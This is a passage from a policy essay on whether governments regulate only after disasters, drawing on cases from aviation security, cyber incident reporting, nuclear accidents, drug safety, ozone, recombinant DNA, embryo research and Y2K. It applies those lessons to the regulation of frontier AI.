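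Prosecutors charged Morris under a computer crime law that Congress had passed in 1986, before the worm existed. He received probation, a fine and community service. Bommasani and colleagues regard the episode as a missed opportunity to fix the internet's early design flaws before commercial growth locked them in. This is plausible, but nobody knows whether an early security mandate would have worked. It might have demanded something engineers could not yet deliver, since a 1976 article they cite held that existing operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure easily. Political interest also did not last. When intrusions alarmed the Clinton administration in the 1990s, Kaplan writes, senior officials did not remember the 1984 directive, if they had ever heard of it.

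### Aviation security

The best-known warnings about American airports before 2001 came from a commission led by Vice President Al Gore. President Clinton appointed it after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996. Many people suspected a bomb, which led the commission to conduct a serious review of terrorism. It delivered its final report in February 1997. Investigators later concluded that the cause was an explosion of vapour in a fuel tank, not a bomb.

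The Gore commission made more than fifty recommendations, including better machines for detecting explosives, a computer system to select risky passengers for extra checks, and federal certification of the private companies that searched passengers and bags. Congress had already ordered the certification in October 1996. A second commission, led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, looked at national security more broadly. It predicted in September 1999 that Americans would "likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers". Early in 2001 it proposed a single agency for homeland security, and in March a congressman introduced a bill to create one.

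The government did not reject either commission's recommendations outright. Airlines had little reason to welcome costlier screening standards, because they paid for screening and hired contractors who competed largely on price. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not propose its certification rule until January 2000 and had not issued the final version by 11 September 2001. The homeland security bill was pending in Congress while the new administration began its own review.

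After hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, the FAA grounded all civilian flights within hours. President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November, 69 days after the attacks. It created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and replaced private screeners with federal employees. The Senate had passed its version 100–0 one month after the attacks, but the House wanted private companies to keep doing the screening under federal supervision, and the two chambers took another five weeks to agree.

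Congress set deadlines in the act. The TSA had one year to put federal screeners in place, and did so on time. It also had to screen all checked bags for explosives by the end of 2002, but some airports couldn't meet that deadline, so Congress gave them longer. Airlines fitted temporary bars to cockpit doors within weeks, but the permanent standard for stronger doors did not apply until April 2003.

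Full compliance with the Gore commission's recommendations probably would not have stopped the attacks. Airlines were already using the passenger selection system it had supported, and the system flagged about half of the nineteen hijackers. Being flagged usually led to an extra luggage check, because the rules assumed that a terrorist would hide a bomb in a suitcase and stay off the plane. The act replaced the private screening companies, which earlier proposals had sought only to improve.

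### Attacks on infrastructure

The 2001 act also made the TSA responsible for pipeline security. For almost twenty years the agency gave pipeline companies voluntary guidelines on computer security. Congress considered stricter rules for critical infrastructure in 2012, but a filibuster blocked the Senate bill. Business groups opposed it even after its sponsors made the security standards voluntary.

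In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to design a national strategy, called for a law requiring infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks. Without such a law, a company could keep an attack secret, and officials might not learn that others were in danger. That December, investigators discovered that hackers had entered government and company networks through software made by the firm SolarWinds. On 7 May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The company shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast, and motorists emptied petrol stations. Colonial paid about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline after five days.

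On 28 May, three weeks after the attack, the TSA used its existing authority under the 2001 act to order the operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within twelve hours and to name a person responsible for security. A second directive in July required specific protective measures. These orders expire unless the agency renews them, and it did not propose permanent rules until November 2024.

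Congress moved more slowly. In December 2021 its negotiators left an incident-reporting provision out of the annual defence bill. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022, ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack. It requires covered companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* links the law to SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, and adds that fear of attacks connected to conflicts such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it more urgent. The invasion began less than three weeks before the law passed, so the Colonial Pipeline attack alone does not explain its passage.

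Before the statute could bind any company, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to decide who must report and which incidents counted as serious. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to finish, then its own target of May 2026. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), the agency blamed the number of public comments and said it wanted to simplify the requirements. It postponed public meetings planned for the spring when its parent department's funding lapsed, and held them in June with more than 1,200 participants.

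CISA also missed the September date and sent a final version of the rule for White House review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and reporting remained voluntary for most companies. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, almost five years after the law.

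The size of the task explains part of the delay. The proposal would require about 316,000 organisations in sixteen sectors to report, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Around 72,000 of them are defence contractors that already report incidents to the Pentagon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). CISA therefore had to work out how the new duty would fit with the old one. But much of the wait was deliberate. Congress gave the agency two years to propose the rule and another eighteen months to finish it, so even on schedule it would have come more than four years after the Colonial attack.

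### Nuclear safety

Engineers had a specific warning of the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which used the same make of reactor. Misleading instruments led the operators to reduce the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote that the same mistake at full power could uncover the reactor core, and he proposed new instructions for operators. Another department raised technical objections, which nobody answered, and the company had still not sent out the instructions when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake on 28 March 1979.

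The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had the power to order changes when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979. Within weeks, similar reactors shut down for modifications. The commission published a long plan of further reforms in May 1980, and plants spent years carrying it out.

International rules came later still, because governments regarded reactor safety as a national matter. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued voluntary guidelines on how a country should tell its neighbours about a radioactive release that might cross a border. Soviet engineers had a warning in 1983, when tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The designers told other plants about the effect but had not corrected it when it contributed to the explosion at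 Chernobyl on 26 April 1986.

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, IAEA member states adopted a convention that requires countries to give early notice of such accidents, and it entered into force that October. It helped that the drafters started from guidelines written in 1985, and that the duty was narrow and hard for governments to refuse openly after a radioactive cloud had crossed Europe.

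Governments found it much harder to agree on how countries should run their own reactors. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl, and it entered into force in October 1996. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western governments were worried about the ageing Soviet-designed reactors in its successor states and in eastern Europe. The convention sets general obligations and requires members to submit reports for other members to review, but it has no inspectors or penalties.

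### Medicines

Drug safety offers a useful comparison because it did not involve national security. Under a 1906 American law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against impure or falsely labelled medicines, but companies could sell new drugs without testing them. FDA officials publicly displayed harmful products that they had no legal power to act against, including a cosmetic that blinded women. In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the 1906 law.

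Makers of patent medicines opposed the bill to strengthen federal drug regulation, and so did many newspapers that depended on their advertising. The Senate passed versions of the bill in 1935 and March 1937. The 1935 version failed when the House and Senate could not agree on whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should regulate drug advertising.

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and the company had tested the mixture for flavour but not for safety. The mixture killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and recovered most of the supply, but it had clear power to seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that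 it contained alcohol when it contained none.

President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The act required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This requirement took effect immediately, while most of the rest of the act took effect a year later. The act passed partly because of the deaths, but also because a separate law three months earlier had given the Federal Trade Commission authority over drug advertising, which settled the dispute that had stopped the earlier bill.

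### How long each step took

The table gives the main dates. The second column shows time before the event, the fourth and fifth columns show time after the event, and the last column shows time after the law or treaty.

| Case | Warning or proposal | Event | First official response | Main law or treaty | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, the film | Ware's paper, April 1967 (16 years) | Reagan sees *WarGames*, 4 June 1983 | Directive NSDD-145, 17 September 1984 (15 months) | Computer Security Act, January 1988 (4 years 7 months) | No single date |
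| Computers, the worm | Ware's paper, April 1967 (21 years) | Morris worm, 2 November 1988 | Emergency response team, late 1988 (weeks) | None specific to the worm | None |
| Aviation | Gore commission's final report, February 1997 (4 years 7 months) | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Grounding of flights (same day) | Aviation and Transportation Security Act, 19 November 2001 (69 days) | Federal screeners in place, November 2002 (1 year) |
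| Infrastructure | Solarium Commission, March 2020 (14 months) | Colonial Pipeline, 7 May 2021 | First TSA directive, 28 May 2021 (3 weeks) | CIRCIA, March 2022 (10 months) | Final rule still under review, 11 November 2026 (4 years 8 months) |
| Nuclear, United States | Dunn's memo, February 1978 (13 months) | Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | Shutdowns for modification, spring 1979 (weeks) | Regulator relied mainly on existing powers | Action plan, May 1980, then years of work |
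| Nuclear, notification | IAEA guidelines, January 1985 (15 months) | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Drafting of the convention, summer 1986 (3 months) | Notification convention, 26 September 1986 (5 months) | In force, 27 October 1986 (1 month) |
| Nuclear, safety standards | Ignalina tests, 1983 (about 3 years) | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Work on the notification convention came first | Convention on Nuclear Safety, June 1994 (8 years 2 months) | In force, October 1996 (2 years 4 months) |
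| Medicines | Copeland's bill, June 1933 (4 years) | Sulfanilamide deaths, autumn 1937 | Seizures by the FDA (days) | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 25 June 1938 (8 months) | New-drug rule at once, most of the rest after 1 year |

In several cases someone had drafted at least part of the remedy before the event. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on preparing for an AI crisis, gabsherm argues that crisis legislation in Congress normally works this way, with most of a law's contents determined by proposals already on paper and people whom legislators already trust. gabsherm cites CIRCIA, which drew heavily on the Solarium Commission's recommendations. The commission made more than eighty, and the government carried out about 80 percent of them over the following five years. The notification convention and the drug act also drew on earlier texts.

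But two of the most important provisions were new. Copeland's original bill did not require companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, and legislators added this requirement after the sulfanilamide deaths. The Gore commission's plan did not include federal airport screeners either. An existing draft helps legislators act quickly, while the details of the disaster influence what they add. That influence improved the medicines law, but it can also lead governments to focus on the last attack, as when a suspected bomb on Flight 800 led the Gore commission to concentrate on luggage.

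Where agencies had standing authority, as the FAA, the TSA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did, they took emergency measures within weeks or less. Acting was harder for the FDA, which lacked that authority. Speed also depends on how many people an order covers. The TSA's first pipeline directive went to around a hundred operators the agency already knew, and the law let it skip the usual public consultation. CISA, by contrast, has to define terms that work for hospitals, banks and dams, publish them, answer the comments and defend the result if someone sues.

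Detailed rules do not always take years. The drug act could work from the first day because it required companies to submit their evidence and wait 60 days while the FDA decided whether to object, so legislators did not have to specify what made each type of drug safe. The aviation act had a fixed deadline and a large budget. CIRCIA also had a deadline, but CISA faced no consequences when the deadline passed, and companies could carry on as before until the agency finished the rules. A law that forbids an activity until the regulator has reviewed it gives companies a reason to want a quick review, whereas under CIRCIA a delay gives them more time before they have to comply.

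### The selection problem

These five histories do not show that governments need a disaster before they act. Each includes an event followed by official action, but the events are the reason these cases are famous. Suppose a country passes 100 safety laws, 40 after disasters and 60 without one. A historian who starts with well-known disasters and looks for the laws that followed will find up to 40, all preceded by a disaster, and would find the same thing if the other 60 did not exist. To learn whether disasters are necessary, a researcher has to start with a list of laws, chosen without regard to how they came about, and count how many were passed without a disaster.

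The same problem weakens Chatham House's claim that international regimes "have rarely emerged from foresight alone". Its two examples, Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, were chosen because they were disasters, so they cannot show how often regimes emerge without one. The claim may still be true, but showing that would require a count of treaties that includes those negotiated in quiet times.

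Such histories also leave out disasters that led to no law. The closest example here is the Morris worm, which disabled a large part of the internet and led to a response team and a prosecution, but no new statute aimed at the problem. If most disasters lead to no law, waiting for one is a poor plan even for someone who believes that only a disaster can bring about regulation.

Hindsight also affects which warnings people remember. Ware looks far-sighted because computer intrusions became common, but few people remember the warnings from 1967 that came to nothing. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) that months before September 2001, the FBI had the information it needed to determine that terrorists were training for attacks with aircraft. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix recommended checking flight schools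 for extremists, and in August agents in Minnesota detained a suspicious flight student. These reports stand out today because people know they mattered, but at the time they were among thousands of others, and neither described the plot. Judging the officials fairly requires knowing how many equally credible warnings they received that turned out to be false.

One can also easily find a disaster for any law by looking back far enough. CIRCIA followed SolarWinds by fifteen months, Colonial Pipeline by ten and the invasion of Ukraine by less than three weeks, and a supporter of the disaster theory could cite any of them. A proper test would set the time limit and the minimum harm before looking at the cases. With a limit of one year and at least one death, the drug and aviation acts would count as responses to a disaster, but CIRCIA would not, because nobody died in the pipeline attack.

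Historians rarely write about disasters that were prevented. If Babcock & Wilcox had sent out Dunn's instructions in 1978, they might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, and few people would then have heard of the plant or his memo.

Even in these five cases, governments took some action without a disaster. Congress made computer intrusion a federal crime two years before the Morris worm, Reagan's directive followed a work of fiction, and the Senate had passed the drug bill twice before anyone took the elixir. A pessimist could argue that these steps were weak, since Congress cut back the directive within four years and the drug bill still lacked its most important clause. That is a better argument than claiming that nothing happens before a disaster, because it concerns the strength of laws rather than their existence, but it needs the same kind of evidence. The Convention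 on Nuclear Safety is a case against it, since the convention has no penalties even though it followed Chernobyl.

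## When have governments acted before a disaster?

Governments arguably acted before a disaster on the ozone layer, genetic engineering, research on human embryos and the year-2000 computer problem. These are famous cases, so they can show that early action happens but not how often. They differ in how much governments had decided before anyone observed harm.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could deplete the ozone layer. Manufacturers used these cheap, non-toxic gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer, so the danger was serious if the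 chemists were right, but nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

American officials acted on the hypothesis anyway. Congress held hearings before the end of the year, according to Pielke in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. In 1977 it let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove harm first. In March 1978 the EPA and two other agencies banned CFCs as propellants in most sprays. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) credits the ban with eliminating nearly half of American CFC consumption.

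The US ban on CFCs in aerosol sprays was fully anticipatory, but it was also fairly easy. Many manufacturers had already switched to other gases or to mechanical pumps, and CFC releases from sprays had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). The Consumer Product Safety Commission (1977) reported an estimate that the spray industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, while consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year because sprays without CFCs were cheaper. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no such cheap alternative. The EPA expected to decide in 1979 whether to control those uses, but imposed no limits on them before the international treaty. By 1985, growth in refrigeration, foam and solvents had pushed American CFC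 use above its pre-1974 level.

Governments were slower to agree on a treaty. The Vienna Convention, adopted on 22 March 1985, required members to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures", but it did not limit any chemical. Negotiators had also been working on a protocol to control CFCs but could not finish it. A resolution attached to UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) provided for further negotiations and authorised a conference to adopt the protocol, "if possible in 1987".

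Eight weeks after the Vienna meeting, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. It was about 40 percent below its 1960s level, whereas standard models had predicted only small changes for at least the next decade. Formal negotiations on CFC limits opened in December 1986, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production and consumption from 1986 levels by 1998.

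Sources disagree about whether the ozone hole caused the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, calls the treaty "preventive action on a global scale" in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). He told the US Senate that most scientists then regarded the hole as an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the latitudes where most people live. By contrast, IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the discovery of the hole as a spur to the Protocol. Negotiators left the hole out of their official discussions, but they almost certainly knew about it. The *New York Times* printed a NASA satellite map of it in November 1985, and a NASA scientist showed similar pictures to delegates. Benedick also had a personal interest in presenting his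 treaty as foresighted.

The evidence from ozone is mixed. Before anyone knew of the hole, governments had the American spray ban, a framework treaty, a draft protocol and a target date, but no binding international limit on CFCs. They agreed to limits after the hole was discovered, though before anyone had proved its cause. In March 1988, an international panel established that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe and Asia, and in June 1990 the protocol's members agreed to replace the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In the terms used earlier, the hole was a warning shot, because it revealed the danger over an almost uninhabited continent. Governments had already prepared most of their response by then.

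### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other prominent scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to suspend the most worrying types of recombinant DNA experiment until they understood the hazards better, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

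About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to end the pause for most experiments and to match precautions to the estimated risk. One precaution was to use bacteria with genetic defects that would stop them surviving outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued detailed guidelines based on these ideas in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and set four levels of physical containment for the rest.

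Of the four cases, this is the clearest case of acting before a disaster, because no accident prompted it. It also had the least legal force. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines or risk losing their grants, while private companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced several bills to cover everyone, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them. Critics have since argued that researchers kept control of the agenda. The organisers of Asilomar limited it to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

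### Human embryo research in Britain

Louise Brown, the first person conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Britain in July 1978. The technique also gave scientists human embryos to study, and no British law regulated this research. In 1982 the government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its July 1984 report recommended a statutory licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around day 14, the first trace of the body's main axis appears and an embryo can no longer split into twins. Inspectors could also check a limit set in days.

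Embryo research remained in dispute after the Warnock report. Three committee members opposed all such research, and in February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a private member's bill that would have banned it. The bill's opponents blocked it by using up the time for debate. Two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority that year, and scientists and patients' groups campaigned to explain how the research could help prevent inherited disease. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November, and the authority it created began licensing in August 1991, seven years after the report.

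IVF had been in use for thirteen years by 1990, so the British law did not anticipate the technology as a whole. But its 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory meets the strict standard for being in time, because nobody could then keep one alive for anything like that long. Two research teams first came close in 2016, and they stopped their experiments at about 13 days because of the limit. The British case also shows that a slow legislature can still act early if the capability it wants to control is far enough away.

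### The year-2000 problem and the invisibility of prevention

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save expensive computer memory, so many systems would treat the year 2000 as 1900. A bank might miscalculate interest, or a control system might shut down. Some programmers had warned of this since the 1970s, but most organisations began serious repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. President Clinton created a council to coordinate the work in February 1998, and that October Congress gave companies legal protection for sharing information about faults. The Commerce Department estimated American spending at about $100 billion, including around $8.5 billion by the federal government.

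Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. An American spy-satellite system could not process data for a few days. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of about 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that countries and organisations that had done little to prepare for Y2K, including Italy and many schools and small businesses, also had few serious failures. This is a better argument for the sceptics than the lack of disruption on the night itself. Defenders of the effort reply that late starters relied less on old software and could install repairs that suppliers had already made for more careful customers. Both sides are probably partly right. The comparison suggests that many organisations could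 have waited and fixed minor systems when they failed. We can't conclude much from it about banks or power companies, because hardly any of those in rich countries left their main systems unrepaired.

The quiet night was almost useless as evidence. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 50 percent chance that the danger was real, and that repairs had a 95 percent chance of preventing disaster if it was. Imagine 200 versions of the world:

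- in 100 the danger is not real, and all 100 have a quiet New Year;
- in 100 the danger is real, and repairs give 95 of them a quiet New Year;
- of the 195 quiet worlds, 95 therefore faced a real danger, which is 49 percent.

A peaceful New Year should have lowered this person's estimate of the chance that the repairs were necessary from 50 percent to 49. The more effective the repairs, the less the result reveals about whether they were needed. The cost of prevention is exact and public, but a politician cannot show voters the disaster that did not happen. This fits the finding that voters do not reward spending on preparedness.

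People can still judge whether prevention was worthwhile from evidence other than the outcome. For the year-2000 problem, they could count the faults engineers found when they set test clocks forward. To test the risk of recombinant DNA, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The experiments suggested that the risk was much smaller than scientists had feared, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. Ozone is unusual because instruments could track both the chlorine and the damage to the ozone layer, so scientists could observe the treaty's benefit.

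### The conditions that recur

Six conditions come up repeatedly in explanations of early action. The table shows how far each applied.

| Condition | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Embryo research | Year 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, five US makers of bulk CFCs in 1978 | Yes, a small number of laboratories, many on federal grants | Yes, a few clinics and laboratories | No, countless organisations |
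| Available substitutes | At first only for sprays | Yes, weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | Partly, research within 14 days | Yes, repaired software |
| Measurable harm | Partly, no observed loss until 1985 | No | No, the objection was moral | Yes, engineers could test for faults |
| A deadline | Partly, a target of 1987 | Partly, a pause that scientists wanted to end | No | Yes |
| A trusted expert body | Yes | Yes | Yes, though members disagreed | Partly |
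| Little military rivalry | Yes | On the surface | Yes | Yes |

The availability of substitutes probably matters most, and the ozone case comes close to an experiment testing this. In 1978 the American government banned CFCs in sprays, which had a cheap replacement, but not in refrigerators, which had none. The same companies supplied the chemicals for both, and the scientific evidence against both uses was the same. Substitutes also changed what companies wanted. In 1980 DuPont, which had a quarter of the world CFC market, patented a process for making a leading alternative, and Pielke argues that the prospect of selling replacements led it to support regulation. In September 1986, three months before formal talks began, an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. Regulation also made research into substitutes profitable, so it is unclear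 which came first.

Tobacco suggests that few producers and measurable harm are not enough to bring prompt regulation when there is no safe substitute. A few large companies dominated the American market, and by the 1950s researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. But the companies had no safe cigarette to sell, and they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the science. Bommasani and colleagues date the first regulation to 1966, and it required only a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous".

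Governments can act early even when the public is not especially alarmed. In an American poll taken around the time of the Montreal Protocol, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. It also matters whether those who pay for prevention are the ones it protects. The organisations that repaired their computers before 2000 were mostly protecting themselves, whereas a CFC manufacturer would bear the cost of protecting everyone else.

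### Does frontier AI meet these conditions?

Frontier AI most resembles these cases in having few producers. A regulator could invite the chief executives of all the leading developers to one meeting. But AI models are harder to control than CFCs because they can be copied. Some developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, have published models that anyone can download, and users can modify these models and remove their safeguards. Buying a product that contained CFCs, such as hairspray, did not give customers the means to make more. Governments also lack the leverage that NIH had over university laboratories, because the leading AI companies do not depend on research grants.

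AI companies can offer safer substitutes when the danger comes from particular uses of a model, but not when it comes from the model's general capability. A company can sell a model that refuses to help design pathogens and still serve nearly all its customers, just as biologists could continue most of their work with weakened bacteria. Narrow tools can also replace a general model for some tasks. But if the danger comes from general skill at programming or planning, customers are paying for the same skill that regulators would want to limit. The ozone case suggests that governments should find it easier to require safeguards than to restrict how capable models may become. Companies might welcome such rules if they had better safeguards than their competitors, as DuPont had better replacements.

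The evidence on measurable harm is mixed. Developers and governments can test a model for dangerous skills before release, which is more than anyone could do with CFCs in 1974. However, Bommasani and colleagues call AI's scientific foundations immature and say that evaluation lacks a rigorous science. Measurements also proved unreliable in the ozone case. American and Japanese satellites failed to signal the Antarctic losses because their software rejected readings far below what atmospheric models predicted. And according to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without visible effect before it crossed a threshold and ozone collapsed. A series of reassuring test results may therefore be a poor guide to the next model. Governments can still legislate without measurements, as Britain did when it regulated embryo research over a moral objection.

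AI has no fixed deadline, as the Y2K bug did, and while experts disagree about timing, a government can always choose the later estimate. But people can set deadlines. The Vienna resolution set 1987 as the date for an ozone protocol before countries had agreed what it should contain, and negotiators met that date. Such a deadline works only if missing it is embarrassing or damaging. It was neither for the American cybersecurity agency when it missed its deadline for incident-reporting rules.

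A trusted expert body is the condition governments can do most to create. About 150 scientists from various countries worked on the ozone assessment of the mid-1980s, and Benedick considers their shared data a prerequisite for agreement. Britain trusted the Warnock committee partly because most of its members did not work in IVF. For AI, Chatham House regards the government AI safety institutes as strong candidates because they already test models together and have agreements with developers, but it says they need political legitimacy and secure funding. The institutes also depend on the companies, which control most of the information about what their systems can do, whereas atmospheric scientists could fly their own instruments. AI experts still disagree about whether the worst dangers are real. Ozone scientists also disagreed about the threat, which the National Academy of Sciences suggested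 in 1982 was smaller than it had thought, but they broadly agreed on what measurements would settle the question.

AI differs most from all four cases in the military rivalry surrounding it. Officials in Washington and Beijing believe that AI might decide a war, which no general believed about CFCs. The ozone negotiators faced fierce rivalry, but it was commercial. Benedick recalls finding an official European Community instruction on the letterhead of a French chemical company.

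Recombinant DNA is a partial exception. In the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly began a large biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering, and the Asilomar scientists had no influence over it. The American guidelines could coexist with that programme because they set safety rules for laboratories and let most of the research continue. Similar AI rules could withstand the argument that regulation lets rivals get ahead.

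## Does a crisis produce law, and is the law any good?

Research on disasters suggests that crises often lead to no law at all, and legal scholars disagree about the quality of the laws that do follow. Many people expect a crisis to make governments act on frontier AI if they have not acted early, but this is reassuring only if crises reliably lead to sound laws.

### How a stalled proposal becomes law

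In Kingdon's model, problems, proposals and politics each develop at their own pace. Officials notice a problem because a statistic gets worse, an existing programme draws complaints or a disaster strikes. Specialists refine their proposals whether or not anyone in power is interested, and the proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. Politics changes with elections, lobbying and the public mood. When a window opens, someone still has to persuade legislators that a particular proposal solves the problem they are now worried about. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They need a finished proposal, because legislators often lose interest before anyone can write a new one.

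The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American rules on company accounts, fits the model closely. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) uses Kingdon's ideas to explain how the act passed. The problem was accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001. The proposals were much older. In the 1970s Congress had considered barring accounting firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tried again in 1999 and 2000 but won only a partial ban. The politics changed in 2002, when the share of Americans with confidence in big business fell from 28 to 20 percent and congressional elections were approaching.

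Even then the Senate did not act until the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to a huge fraud in June 2002. President Bush signed the act five weeks later, on 30 July. It banned two services that Levitt had been unable to include in his own rule. Enron's collapse also helped to pass a stalled campaign finance bill, although, as Romano points out, Enron's political donations had nothing to do with its bankruptcy. A crisis can help to pass whatever proposal is already waiting, including one that would not have prevented it.

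Kingdon's model explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, because a historian can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood behind any law that has passed. The model also deals mainly with how an issue gets onto the agenda, and a proposal that gets there can still lose the vote. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe getting onto the agenda as the result of joining the streams.

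### Which events change the agenda

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups then tried to widen or contain the issue, and their success depended on the event and on who was already active in the field.

Lecture slides on Birkland's work from MIT OpenCourseWare compare congressional testimony about earthquakes and hurricanes. In hearings about a specific disaster, both sets of witnesses talked mostly about relief. In other hearings, earthquake witnesses talked about the national programme for reducing earthquake risk, while hurricane witnesses still talked about relief. Scientists and engineers had organised around the earthquake programme, but hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates. Without people who argue for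 prevention, even a severe disaster may lead only to payments for the victims.

According to DeLeo and colleagues, an event is also more powerful if it is severe, if people agree on what problem it revealed, and if a suitable agency already exists. It helps too if the event seems unforeseeable, because officials can then admit that something went wrong without accepting blame. An AI disaster may not meet this last condition. After years of public warnings, a politician who responded to one would have to explain why nobody had acted earlier.

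Attention alone does not settle a dispute over values. School shootings in the United States attract intense attention but seldom lead to new policy, because each side uses the event to promote its own account of the cause. A new law is also not proof that legislators learned anything. DeLeo and colleagues examined eleven federal COVID-19 laws that Congress passed between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. The laws paid for testing, treatment and economic relief or loosened existing rules, and none of them tried to prevent another pandemic. The study ended during the pandemic, so it does not cover later reforms, but public attention was already at its height.

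### A crisis without a statute

Between May and July 2017, hackers took personal data on about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a company that keeps credit records. The data included names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, enough to open a bank account in someone else's name. The hackers got in through a software flaw, though a patch had been available since March. Equifax announced the breach on 7 September, its chief executive left within three weeks, and several congressional committees questioned him in October.

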